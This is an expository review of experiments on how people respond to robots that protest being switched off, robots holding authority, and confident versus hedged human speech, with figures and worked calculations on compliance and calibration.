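Three earlier experiments that Őrsi and colleagues review allow a rough comparison of the different words experimenters have used to ask people to switch off a robot. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) had people play Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with a robot called iCat. They told participants that the study was about how a robot develops a personality through play, and that switching the robot off would erase its personality and memories. Everybody switched it off, but sympathy for the robot delayed them. They hesitated almost three times as long if it had been intelligent and agreeable during the game.

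Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had the robot protest against being switched off in half of their sessions. The experimenter mentioned switching it off only as an option, saying, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." About a third of the people who heard the protest left the robot on. This appears to be the experiment that The Register covered.

In an experiment by Spatola (2019), a human asked participants to switch off a robot while the robot protested. Participants who believed that the mind is separate from the body were more likely to switch it off, perhaps because they found it harder to imagine that a machine could have a mind.

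| Experiment | What the human said | Participants who left the robot on |
|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Asked for the switch-off and described what it would erase | None |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Mentioned that they could switch it off if they liked | About a third of those who heard the protest |
| Spatola | Asked for the switch-off | No count published |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Gave an instruction before the task and reassurance if a student resisted or was unsure | 33% at first, none in the end |
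| Sembroski and colleagues | Gave an instruction, with high or low authority | Defiance with low authority and an ingroup robot, no percentage in the abstract |

In Horstmann and colleagues' study, the experimenter casually offered participants the option of switching off the robot, and about a third left it on. In Őrsi and colleagues' study, the experimenter instructed participants to switch off the robot, and about a third did not do so straight away. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a definite instruction is no better than a casual offer at getting people to switch off a robot that objects.

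Counting only what people finally did leads to the opposite conclusion. About a third left the robot on after the offer, but nobody did after the instruction and, where needed, the reassurance. The rates of initial refusal may also have differed. Őrsi and colleagues do not report how many of the 35 students in Hungary were unsure and how many resisted, but if it was half each, about 17% refused at first, which is half the rate after the offer.

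Leaving the robot on also meant something different in the two experiments. People who were told they could switch it off "if you would like to" disobeyed nobody by leaving it on, and may have done so because they felt sorry for it, were curious, or saw no reason to switch it off. People who were instructed to switch it off had to go against the experimenter or ask for guidance. If the entitlement account is right, an operator who wants a machine off should not present switching it off as optional.

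But the experiments differed in much more than wording. They took place in different laboratories and used different tasks, and the participants had different experiences with the robot before it objected. The students in Hungary spoke to the robot in English, a foreign language for them. The timing of the instruction may also have mattered. The students heard it before the task and heard nothing more from the experimenter until they had either decided or asked, so the robot spoke last. An operator who repeated the same words after the robot's plea might get a different result.

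Sampling also adds uncertainty. With 106 people, a rate of 33% has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 42%, and the rate from Horstmann and colleagues has its own uncertainty. Two similar percentages from samples of this size could easily come from populations whose true rates differ by 10 percentage points or more.

A single laboratory could settle the question by randomly assigning people to hear an offer, a request or an order, with everything else the same. If 33% of people would leave the robot on after an offer and 20% after an order, the researchers would need about 177 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all three wordings would take about 530 people, five times as many as Őrsi and colleagues had in total. The researchers should also record people's first and final responses separately, since an operator may care about both.

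### Loyalty to a robot

The experiment by Sembroski and colleagues is part of a research programme on groups of humans and robots. Indiana University's *Group effects in human robot interaction* explains that the programme exists because people may treat outsiders more negatively and may compete more in groups than alone. If the same is true with robots, a robot teammate could have more influence than a human outsider, as the group account predicts.

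Fraune (2020) provides some support for this in *Our Robots, Our Team*. She had people play a game in which both teams included humans and robots. Players favoured humans over robots and their own team over the other. When these preferences conflicted, they typically favoured a robot on their own team over a human on the other. This held for both humanoid and machine-like robots. However, the study measured how people treated the other players, not whose instructions they followed. An experimenter is also not an opponent, and usually has authority that a rival player lacks.

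Loyalty also seems to depend on whether the robot does its job well. Steain and colleagues (2019), in *The black sheep effect*, compared reactions to robots from people's own group and from another group. People trusted the robot from their own group more when it was competent, but less when it was incompetent, and they kept a greater distance from it than from an equally incompetent outsider. If the same holds for instructions, membership of a team would make a robot more influential only until it makes obvious mistakes. An operator who points out a teammate robot's errors might then do better than one who relies on rank. (The evidence comes mainly from questionnaires and from how far away people stood. Competence had no detectable effect on which robot they chose to interact with.)

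Wright and colleagues provide more recent evidence on groups and compliance. Their tower-building experiment used a manager robot, Alex, and a partner robot, Kit, which brought the blocks. The researchers varied the relationship between the robots, not the participant's relationship with either of them. For 25 participants, Alex and Kit were a team that had trained together. For the other 25, the robots had trained separately and were meeting for the first time. The change worked as intended, as participants who met the team rated the robots' shared history at 5.81 on average, compared with 2.86 for the others.

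Kit made scripted errors, and Alex responded by giving every participant the same three instructions, word for word and in the same order. After Kit delivered a block of the wrong colour, Alex told participants to get the right one themselves. When Kit got stuck pushing a block against a wall, Alex told them to pick Kit up and move it back. Finally, Kit ran into the tower and drove in circles, and Alex told participants to switch it off.

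Participants who met the team carried out 19 of 75 instructions (25%) exactly, while those who met the two strangers carried out 32 of 75 (43%). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.035) in an analysis that accounted for each person receiving three instructions. Five of the 25 participants who met the team switched Kit off, compared with 10 of the 25 who met the strangers. This difference is in the same direction, but with so few people, chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in five.

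Many participants preferred to help Kit. When it was stuck, 11 people in the team condition moved the block so that it could try again, compared with 4 in the other condition. One person in the team condition wrote afterwards that they had encouraged Kit because it was trying its best, and asked how else it would learn. Of the 15 people who switched Kit off, 5 apologised to it.

In both the tower experiment and Sembroski and colleagues' experiment, people were less willing to act against a robot when they had reason to see it as part of a group. This does not establish that group ties protect robots from being switched off, because in the tower experiment Alex, another robot in the same group, gave the instruction to switch off Kit. If participants had come to see themselves as members of that group, they had as much reason to be loyal to Alex as to Kit. Wright and colleagues also suggest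 that participants may not have felt part of the group and simply copied the tolerance that the robots seemed to show each other.

Participants in the team condition may instead have protected Kit because the script led them to expect it to recover, rather than out of loyalty. In that condition, Alex said, "Sometimes Kit needs additional time to calibrate." In the other, Alex said, "Sometimes robots need time to calibrate so Kit probably does too." The first line sounds like experience with Kit, while the second is a hedged guess based on robots in general. Somebody who believed the first would have better grounds for thinking that Kit's problems were temporary, and so for giving it another chance and leaving it switched on. Participants in the team condition also rated Kit as more competent (5.03 on average, compared with 4.33).

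The three instructions also give some evidence on how an instruction's severity affects whether people follow it. Across both conditions, 56% of participants got the right block themselves, but only 16% moved Kit and 30% switched it off. If only severity mattered, switching Kit off should have been the least popular. The researchers suggest that people may have been reluctant to touch a robot. Seven people also found an easier way to keep building, by taking the stuck block and leaving Kit where it was. Because each instruction followed a different error and the order was fixed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of severity from these other reasons.

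Comparing the 30% who switched Kit off with the two thirds of students in Hungary who switched off NAO straight away does not show that people are more likely to follow a human's order than a robot's. The students had an explicit instruction from the experimenter, while Wright and colleagues did not tell participants whether they had to follow the robots' instructions. A fairer test would have a human and a robot give the same order in the same room, and would tell everybody in advance whether the order was binding.

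The human researcher's introduction also differed between the two conditions. In the team condition, the researcher said that the robots had trained together using the same algorithm, and in the other, that they had trained separately using different ones. An operator might mention such a detail in passing, without intending to affect whether anyone obeys. The robots' dialogue also changed between conditions, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the introduction contributed. Another experiment could test this by keeping the robots' dialogue the same and changing only the researcher's introduction.

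## Experiments that change who holds authority

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, used short descriptions of advisers to explain two seemingly contradictory findings. People gave an algorithm's advice less weight than a human's in some experiments (algorithm aversion) and more weight in others (algorithm appreciation).

Hou and Jung compared the earlier studies and noticed that those reporting aversion to algorithms had usually set the algorithm against a physician or another expert, while those reporting appreciation had mostly set it against an ordinary person, often another participant. In one series of nine studies on moral decisions, people generally preferred a human to a machine, but they preferred the machine when the researchers gave it a success rate of 95% and the doctor 75%.

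### Describing the human and the algorithm

Hou and Jung recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The workers answered questions such as how many people out of 100 would find one of two paintings more creative, always with a number between 0 and 100. They then saw a suggestion and could change their answer. A program generated every suggestion by raising or lowering the worker's own answer by 6 to 9 points, so the advice was about equally far from that answer no matter who seemed to have given it. Hou and Jung measured influence with the same formula as the weight of advice.

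The first two experiments differed only in the descriptions and pictures of the advisers:

| Experiment | Human adviser | Algorithm | Weight given to the human | Weight given to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A fellow worker who had outscored most participants in an earlier experiment | An AI system that had done the same | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Second | A group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity | An algorithm that combined several workers' answers | 0.58 | 0.45 |

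Both gaps were statistically significant, so changing the descriptions was enough to reverse the preference. Because both advisers' descriptions changed at once, these two experiments can't show how much of the reversal came from the human's higher standing.

In the third experiment, Hou and Jung showed each participant one of three human descriptions and one of three algorithm descriptions. Participants gave the human experts a weight of 0.69, compared with 0.41 for the high-scoring worker and 0.44 for a person picked at random. The weights for the three algorithms ranged only from 0.51 to 0.61. With about 43 people per description, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the experts and the high-scoring worker runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.42, so the effect of standing was probably substantial. Differences among the algorithms were too small to detect.

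If this holds outside the laboratory, an organisation could change an operator's influence more by changing how it introduces the operator than how it introduces the machine. Not every credential helps, though, since the worker who had outscored most others had no more influence than the random person. The same credential may have counted for more when it belonged to a machine, since the AI system that had outscored most participants received a weight of 0.61.

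These results exclude most of the recruits. Hou and Jung kept 47 of 120 people in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. They dropped people who failed an attention check, whose first answers were too near the ends of the scale, or whose weight of advice fell below −0.5 or above 1.5 on any question. They set these rules in advance, after a pilot study in which many people dragged the slider at random. But the last rule selects people by the outcome being measured, so it would remove someone who distrusted an adviser enough to move well away from the suggestion. The averages therefore describe people who treated the suggestions as more or less reasonable advice.

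### Competence or position

After each set of questions, participants rated the adviser's "expert power", which corresponds to expert authority, and the power of the adviser's position, which is closer to formal authority. Hou and Jung then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third.

In the first experiment, the human scored 3.0 points lower than the algorithm on expert power (the sum of three seven-point ratings). Each point was associated with 0.037 more weight on the advice, so the difference in rated expertise accounts for 3.0 × 0.037 = 0.11 of the 0.12 gap in influence. In the second experiment, the human scored 3.38 points higher and each point was associated with 0.030 more weight, which accounts for 3.38 × 0.030 = 0.10 of the 0.13 gap. After controlling for rated expertise, Hou and Jung no longer found a detectable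 difference in influence between the human and the algorithm in either experiment.

The accuracy account predicts this, since people followed whoever seemed more competent. However, participants gave their ratings after they had decided how far to follow the advice. Someone who has just moved most of the way to a suggestion has a reason to call its source an expert, which would produce the same correlation. The descriptions also gave nobody the right to direct the participant, so the study could hardly have shown the full effect of formal authority.

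Participants also saw only one adviser at a time, so they never had to choose between a human and an algorithm that disagreed, as a listener must in a conflict case.

### Putting a human or a robot in charge

In *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) came closer to this situation by teaming each participant with a human and a robot and varying which of the two held power. According to McClurg and Wagner's summary, the teammate with authority had significantly more influence, whether it was the human or the robot. The summary gives no sample or effect size, so it shows the direction of the effect but not how much influence an operator would gain from being in charge.

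The entitlement account predicts this result, but the accuracy account can also explain it if people assume that leaders are chosen for their competence. A researcher could distinguish between the two accounts by telling participants that a coin toss chose the leader. If the leader still had more influence, assumed competence would be a poor explanation.

Giving a machine formal authority over a task, with a human who only assists it, could be a problem in workplaces. Suppose a hospital lets software set the operating schedule and asks a nurse to help staff use it. If Hou, Lee and Jung's result carries over, the nurse's objections to a bad schedule would have less influence than if she were in charge and the software advised her.

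Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, seem to have found the opposite. According to the University of Toronto, 32 volunteers did simple tasks with Pepper, a humanoid robot, such as memorising and recalling items in a sequence. For some, Pepper ran the experiment alone. For others, Saunderson ran it and introduced Pepper as a helper. Pepper generally persuaded people less when it was in charge.

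The researchers also varied what they called real authority, or control over rewards and punishments. Everyone did the tasks once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with Pepper fining them for wrong ones. Real authority is separate from rank, since an operator may have the title of supervisor but no say over anyone's pay.

Besides robots' lack of legitimacy, Saunderson suggested that people may feel threatened by a robot in charge. But the two conditions differed in more than the robot's role, because the helper condition also had a human in charge. A full design would have had four groups:

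| | Human experimenter in charge | No human in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper as helper | Tested | Not tested |
| Pepper as authority | Not tested | Tested |

The two tested groups differed in both the robot's role and the human's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of demoting the robot from the effect of adding the human. People may have disliked taking orders from a robot, or they may have listened to Pepper as a helper because Saunderson's introduction implied that a competent person had approved it. The second explanation would make the finding at least as much about the operator as about the robot, and it would fit Chugunova and Sele's hypothesis that people accept a machine's support as long as a human remains in control. Popular Science describes the result similarly, saying that people are more willing to trust a robot that assists a human authority.

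The experiment by Hou, Lee and Jung gives some support to the second reading, that Pepper may have lost influence because it was alone rather than because it was in charge. In their experiment, the human was part of the team whoever held power, and the robot gained influence when it had authority. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks and different kinds of power.

The study was also small. If half of the 32 volunteers were in each group, the difference between groups had to be very large, about one standard deviation, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Toronto researchers also report that men reacted particularly badly to the robot in charge. If half of the volunteers were men, that observation rests on about eight men in each group. Hou, Cheon and Jung, in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, call the role of power in this field largely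 unexplored, and the contrasting results of these two experiments leave much unresolved.

### Robots that run the experiment

People can be quite obedient to a robot experimenter, though less than to a human one. Cormier and colleagues (2013) gave people a tedious computer task under a human or a robot experimenter. Participants obeyed the robot less and protested to it more. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2016) found that about half of the participants kept going for a robot. They detected no effect of the robot's embodiment or of whether it seemed autonomous.

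Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that a human researcher had to introduce the robot as the experimenter in studies like these. The robot got its authority from a person, much as one of Milgram's ordinary men got his from the experimenter who put him in charge. An operator who tells a new employee "the system will take you through it from here" may be giving the system authority in the same way, and may find it hard to take that authority back when the system gets something wrong.

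### Following a supervisor into a mistake

Karli, Cao and Huang (2023), in *What If It Is Wrong*, tested what happens when a machine in a position of authority makes a visible error. In their cooking experiment, an industrial robot arm passed ingredients to participants while a nearby monitor displayed the recipe. In the supervisor role, the robot talked participants through each step. In the subordinate role, it said it was still learning and needed supervision, then waited for participants to ask for each item. Participants rated its authority at 4.38 in the first role and 1.47 in the second, on a scale from 1 (subordinate) to 6 (supervisor).

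In each of two recipes, the robot handed over one wrong ingredient, such as a mushroom instead of a sausage. Participants complied more often when they perceived the robot as higher in rank. Those with a supervisor robot cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials, and those with a subordinate robot did so in none of 35. In four of the nine cases, participants had not noticed the mistake, and in the other five they remarked on it aloud but used the ingredient anyway.

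Eight of the nine cases happened during the first recipe, so 8 of the 15 people with a supervisor robot (53%) used the wrong ingredient then. During the second recipe, the robot said, "Oops. I think I made a mistake," three seconds after the error. One person used the wrong ingredient in that recipe without having noticed the error, but nobody used it after the robot began its admission. Karli and colleagues credit the admission, and a prompt correction probably did help, but by then participants had also seen the robot get one ingredient wrong and had more reason to check.

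Trust ratings alone would not have revealed most of this. After the first recipe, participants rated their trust in the supervisor robot at an average of 63 out of 100 and in the subordinate robot at 58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The nine cases could have explanations other than obedience to rank. A participant who has just asked for a sausage will notice a mushroom, while one waiting for the next instruction may be paying less attention to the recipe. Saying that it was still learning made the robot seem less competent as well as lower in rank. Karli and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that people who knew little about robots may have assumed that the supervisor was always right. The stove was also pretend, so participants did not have to eat what they cooked.

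Karli and colleagues also excluded five people who did not see the robot's rank as intended, all of them from the supervisor condition. This could exaggerate the effect, because people who never accepted the robot as a supervisor were presumably less likely to obey it. But even if the five were included and none had used a wrong ingredient, the rate would be 9 of 40 trials, or about 23%. This is still well above zero, so the exclusions alone do not explain the difference.

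### Less authority and more compliance

Chang and colleagues obtained a result that casts doubt on whether researchers can predict compliance by asking people how much authority an operator or a machine seems to have. They first interviewed 11 researchers who had secretly controlled robots during experiments. To keep participants from suspecting a hidden human, these researchers kept the robot's conversation simple, its replies prompt and its movement regular.

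Chang and colleagues then designed a robot that broke these rules. It chatted freely, paused for half a second to five seconds before replying, moved unevenly, and commented on things behind it. They expected people to think it had unusual abilities or to suspect that a human was controlling it, and to follow it more in either case.

The test took place online in Taiwan. Participants watched videos of Pepper as a museum guide and imagined themselves as the visitor. Pepper then asked them to fill in a questionnaire, walk with it to its charger, donate 1,000 yen to robot research and listen to an advertisement. After exclusions, 942 people remained.

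| | Rule-breaking robot | Ordinary robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests accepted, out of 4 | 3.53 | 3.42 |
| Average rating of authority, out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.09 |

Compliance went up while rated authority went down. Both differences were statistically significant, though the difference in compliance only barely was (p = 0.047). The effects were tiny, with the robot's behaviour accounting for less than 1% of the variation in either measure.

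A mediation analysis suggests how this could happen. Within each condition, people accepted about 0.10 more requests for each additional point of perceived authority. The rule-breaking behaviour lowered the authority rating by 0.21 points, which should have reduced compliance by 0.21 × 0.10, or about 0.02 of a request. But it also raised compliance by 0.13 of a request in some way unrelated to the rating, so the net effect was an increase of 0.11. Perceived authority could therefore matter to compliance in general and still be a poor guide to how a particular behaviour affects it.

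The unexplained 0.13 may just be a matter of liking the robot. Participants described the ordinary robot as cold and rigid, and the chatty one as interesting. The counts for individual requests point the same way. About 99% of people agreed to hear the chatty robot's advertisement, compared with 92% for the ordinary robot, and this one request makes up more than half of the total difference. Somebody who has enjoyed a robot's conversation might well be curious to hear it talk some more. (The published counts add up to averages of 3.66 and 3.54, slightly above the published averages, though the gap between them is about the same.)

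The rating is also questionable because it came from a single item about how much participants felt "the presence of an authority in the room", and some may have been thinking of the museum rather than the robot. A few participants complained about the robot's slow or uneven replies, and Chang and colleagues suggest that such hesitancy did not suit an authoritative guide. This is only weak evidence that pauses lower perceived authority, because four behaviours changed together and the robot that paused was also the better talker.

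Pepper phrased its requests as polite questions, such as "Would you like to fill out a questionnaire about the museum?" Many participants wrote that they were free to refuse whether or not the robot had authority. Authority might predict compliance much better when refusing means defying an order.

### Borrowing status from a human

In Geiskkovitch and colleagues' experiment, people obeyed a robot that seemed autonomous about as much as one that didn't. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, found a larger effect when they made the human behind a machine visible. They gave 86 people illustrated written descriptions of conflicts over things like a lift or a parking space, and asked how likely they would be to let the machine go first.

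Participants put the chance of giving way to a self-driving car at 29% on average when it was empty, and 20 percentage points higher when it was full of passengers. They were also 14 points more willing to give way to a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person see and speak through it, when a user was connected. The social status they assigned to each machine rose by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale when people were in the car or connected to the robot, but it stayed slightly below their own.

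Babel and colleagues note that an empty car may be on its way to collect several people, so its low score suggests that participants thought mostly about the humans they could see. If a listener follows a clinical system more readily when a doctor is standing beside it than when the doctor who configured it is in another building, the reason might be the same.

However, the increases may have simpler explanations. Participants may have let the passengers park out of courtesy to people with somewhere to be, more than out of deference to their car. The versions with people also always came after the versions without, which may have made the purpose of the study obvious. Finally, participants only said what they would do. One man wrote that he would feel "a little cheated" by a telepresence user who was not waiting in person, and he might act on that feeling in front of a real lift.

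People could also differ in how much authority they grant machines to begin with. In *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people in Italy between November 2022 and January 2024, starting with computer science students and recruiting others through their contacts. They use "algority" to mean people's tendency to treat an algorithm as an authority on what is true when they might otherwise defer to a human expert.

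People who trusted automation more were more open to AI replacing experts, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the two answers shared about 7% of their variation (0.26 squared). One question described a small conflict in which a navigation system recommends one route and a friend suggests another. Answers to that question had a correlation of 0.16 with trust in automation, or less than 3% of the variation. Milella and Cabitza doubt that differences of this size would be noticeable in practice.

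People who attached more moral importance to authority were slightly less willing to have an AI judge a criminal case (a correlation of −0.11), and the other scenarios showed no clear relationship. Someone who readily obeys a captain or a manager is therefore not especially likely to obey a computer, and if anything might side with a human operator who has rank. The sample was young and technically educated, and the survey ended before many people had much experience with AI at work, so the correlations may be different now.

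### From rank to manner of speech

Hou and Jung's participants read their advisers' suggestions, so the experiments didn't test the effect of hesitant or confident speech. Their figures still allow a rough prediction. Suppose an operator's "um" and "probably" lowered listeners' rating of the operator's expertise by 3 points, as much as the gap between human and algorithm in the first experiment. At 0.037 per point, the operator's weight of advice would fall by about 0.11. If a listener had guessed that a crowd held 200 people and the operator estimated 300, the listener would then raise the guess by about 11 fewer people.

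The prediction assumes that hesitation lowers perceived expertise by roughly 3 points and has no other effect. Experiments on rank cannot test either assumption, and the second may be wrong because a hedge may also make an order sound like a suggestion.

Rank and manner also convey different information, because a title applies to everything a person says, while a hesitation may concern a single judgement. Suppose a chief engineer is right about 90% of alarms, but sounds unsure about 20% of them and is right about only 60% of those. When she sounds sure, her accuracy is (0.90 − 0.20 × 0.60) / 0.80 = 97.5%. A listener who knows only her title should assume she has a 90% chance of being right about every alarm. One who also listens to how she speaks can tell the 60% cases from the 97.5% cases, without thinking any less of her as an engineer. An experiment that replaces her with a trainee would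 show how much her title influences listeners, but not whether they adjust for how sure she sounds.

An operator's title may change how listeners interpret her hesitation. They might overlook an "um" from a chief engineer because they already consider her an expert, or they might take it more seriously than a trainee's because someone with her experience would not be unsure without a reason. To find out which happens, a researcher would have to let participants hear the same hesitation from people of different rank.

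## Experiments on confident, hesitant and hedged speech

Most experiments on hesitant speech do not involve a machine. Some of the best known are about witnesses in court. Jurors have to decide how much to believe a stranger, and trial lawyers had long advised each other on how a witness should sound.

### Powerless speech in the witness box

In the summer of 1974, researchers recorded every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, producing more than 150 hours of tape. *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) describes a style that many of the witnesses shared. They hedged, filled pauses with "um" and "well", ended statements on a rising note, and often used "sir" and words like "very" and "definitely". Poor and uneducated witnesses spoke this way most often, and women did so more than men. Expert witnesses of both sexes rarely did. The researchers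 called the style "powerless" because of who used it, not because of its effect on listeners.

To measure that effect, they took the testimony of a woman who had been riding in an ambulance with a critically ill friend when it hit a car. An actress recorded it once in the original style and once with most of the powerless features removed, and an actor did the same. The facts stayed the same. In one of the article's examples, "it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" becomes "Twenty minutes." Ninety-six undergraduates each heard one of the four tapes and rated the witness from −5 to +5:

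| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in how convincing the woman seemed, which narrowly missed the usual 5% level. On average across the two witnesses, the powerless style lowered ratings of competence and intelligence by about 2 points each and the other three ratings by about 1.5 points each, so it reduced the witness's apparent ability more than their apparent honesty.

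The prediction from Hou and Jung's figures assumed that hesitation would lower an operator's perceived expertise by about 3 points on a scale with an 18-point range, or 17% of the range. Competence ratings here fell by 20% of their range, so the assumption looks reasonable for a speaker as hesitant as these witnesses.

Few operators are that hesitant, though. The actress's powerless tape contained 73 hesitations, 35 intensifiers such as "very", 22 hedges and a few other features of powerless speech, or about one every four seconds for nine and a half minutes. Her powerful tape had 17 in total. An operator who says "um" once before a recommendation uses far fewer of these features than the powerless tape did, and nobody knows whether the effect would be proportionally smaller. The powerless tape was also two minutes longer, which may have made the students impatient.

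The students only gave their impressions. O'Barr and Lind's better-known 1978 paper with Erickson and Johnson also found that listeners rated speakers who used powerful language more favourably. Early research of this kind established the effect on ratings much more firmly than any effect on persuasion. Areni and Sparks later found, in *Language power and persuasion*, that powerless language changed people's attitudes to an imaginary electronics product both on video and in print, so wording can matter even when nobody hears a voice.

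### How the lawyer handles the witness

A second experiment by Conley and colleagues concerned the person who presents the evidence, whose position is closer to that of an operator with a machine. In one version, a lawyer let the witness answer at length, while in the other the lawyer drew out the same facts with short questions. The researchers suspected that listeners would take the short questions as a sign that the lawyer had little faith in the witness.

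Law students who heard a female witness behaved this way. They estimated the lawyer's opinion of her competence at 3.40 when she spoke at length and 0.82 when she did not. Their own ratings of her were 2.40 and 0.18. Undergraduates who heard a male witness also rated him as more competent when he spoke at length. The other two combinations of listener and witness showed only small differences, some in the opposite direction, so the effect is not reliable. Further analysis suggested that listeners' own opinions followed from what they thought the lawyer believed.

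An operator could reveal an opinion of a machine in the same way. Operators may seem to accept a system's report if they read it all out without stopping, and to doubt it if they query each line, even when the queries are routine. An experiment that varied only the operator's fluency would not test for this.

### Separating hedges from hesitations

The courtroom tapes changed every feature at once, so they cannot show which one caused the harm. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) reports a simulated trial that varied hedges and hesitations separately. Speakers who used few hedges and few hesitations seemed the most authoritative and attractive. Both features also affected how guilty listeners thought the defendant was, a measure closer to a verdict than ratings of the speaker are.

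A later experiment, *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, crossed hedges (such as "maybe") and hesitations (such as "um") with three levels of speaker expertise. The speaker's expertise changed how hedges affected the speaker's perceived authority and how hesitations affected listeners' attitudes to the message. If this pattern is reliable, hesitations may affect listeners' beliefs more than hedges do, and their opinion of the speaker less.

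This result does not test the entitlement account's prediction that hedges reduce compliance more than fillers do, although the two seem to conflict. The prediction is about orders, whereas the listeners in this experiment heard an argument, which they could accept or reject without defying anybody.

The interaction with expertise also bears on whether people overlook a chief engineer's "um" or take it more seriously than a trainee's. Two other findings suggest that listeners compare how a person speaks with how they expect that person to speak. In *The Impact of Age, Speech Style, and Question Form* (2004), 276 potential jurors read a murder trial transcript in which a witness was 6, 10 or 22 years old. Powerless speech damaged the adult's credibility more than the children's. There is also experimental evidence that high-status experts have more influence when they speak powerfully, and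 low-status experts when they do not.

On this evidence, the engineer has more to lose from hesitating than the trainee does. A trainee who sounds very sure may even lose influence, perhaps because listeners dislike such confidence from a trainee. But neither finding concerns a speaker commenting on a machine. If a chief engineer hesitates over an alarm, listeners may conclude that the alarm is a difficult one, and they might think no less of her.

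### Preferring the confident adviser

Speakers can also express confidence in numbers, which can be checked against how often they are right. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had students compare two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

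A small example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose both advisers expect the same ten stocks to rise, and seven do. The moderate adviser gave each stock a 70% chance and the extreme adviser gave each 95%. One common measure of such forecasts, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. Lower is better:

moderate adviser: 0.7 × (1 − 0.70)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.70)² = 0.21

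extreme adviser: 0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.27

Somebody who knew nothing about stocks and said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the extreme adviser's score. A client who staked money in proportion to the adviser's confidence would be worse off with the extreme adviser.

Price and Stone explain the preference as a "confidence heuristic", in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence affected how many correct judgements students thought the adviser had made. Confidence can thus distort how listeners see the track record they should use to check whether that confidence is justified.

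Many systems display a probability, which could put them at a disadvantage against a person. If a screen shows a 70% chance that a box is short of an item and the operator says, "It's definitely full," the heuristic favours the operator. The listener may not consider that the operator might say "definitely" about everything.

Some listeners distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference between reflective and other people disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. This makes sense, because an adviser who is sure has probably overlooked the difficulty only if the outcome is hard to predict. Similarly, *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) reports that expert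 witnesses were most credible when they showed moderate confidence.

Hedging does not always make a speaker less credible. An operator who says "probably" about an ambiguous scan may seem to understand scans better than one who says "certainly". Saying "probably" about a dial reading that anyone can see would be harder to excuse.

### When the confident speaker turns out to be wrong

The confidence heuristic describes listeners who have little information besides the speaker's confidence. Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested what happens when listeners learn that a witness has made a mistake. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one of their experiments, in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident. At first, people found the confident witness more credible.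 After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

Both witnesses had made the same kind of error, so a listener who simply counted errors would have marked them down equally. A listener who thinks about calibration would not. Suppose a juror believes that half of all confident witnesses are careful people, who are right 90% of the time when they sound sure, and that the other half are bluffers, who are right 50% of the time. Before any error, the juror should think a confident witness has a 70% chance of being right. An error is five times as likely from a bluffer (50%) as from a careful witness (10%), so after one error the chance that the witness is careful falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The chance that the witness's next confident statement is true becomes:

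(1/6 × 0.9) + (5/6 × 0.5) = 57%

Now suppose the juror expects hesitant witnesses to be right 60% of the time. One error is consistent with that, so the estimate can stay at about 60%. The hesitant witness, who started 10 points behind the confident one, is now slightly ahead.

In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Their choices depended on whether a witness had shown good calibration, for instance by being unsure about something that proved wrong, and not on confidence or accuracy alone.

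These results seem to conflict with the finding that students preferred an overconfident financial adviser. The difference may be due to the kind of evidence listeners had to interpret. One clear mistake by a confident witness is easy to notice and remember. An adviser's overconfidence shows only across many forecasts, since even a perfectly calibrated adviser who says 70% is wrong on three stocks in ten. To detect it, a person has to compare the stated probabilities with how often the forecasts were right, and few people do that in their heads.

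An operator who confidently contradicts a machine therefore takes a risk that a hesitant one does not. If the listener later learns that the machine was right, the operator will probably have less influence next time. But where errors surface weeks later, never surface, or become known only to someone else, an overconfident operator may keep an undeserved advantage over both the machine and more careful colleagues.

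### Tone of voice

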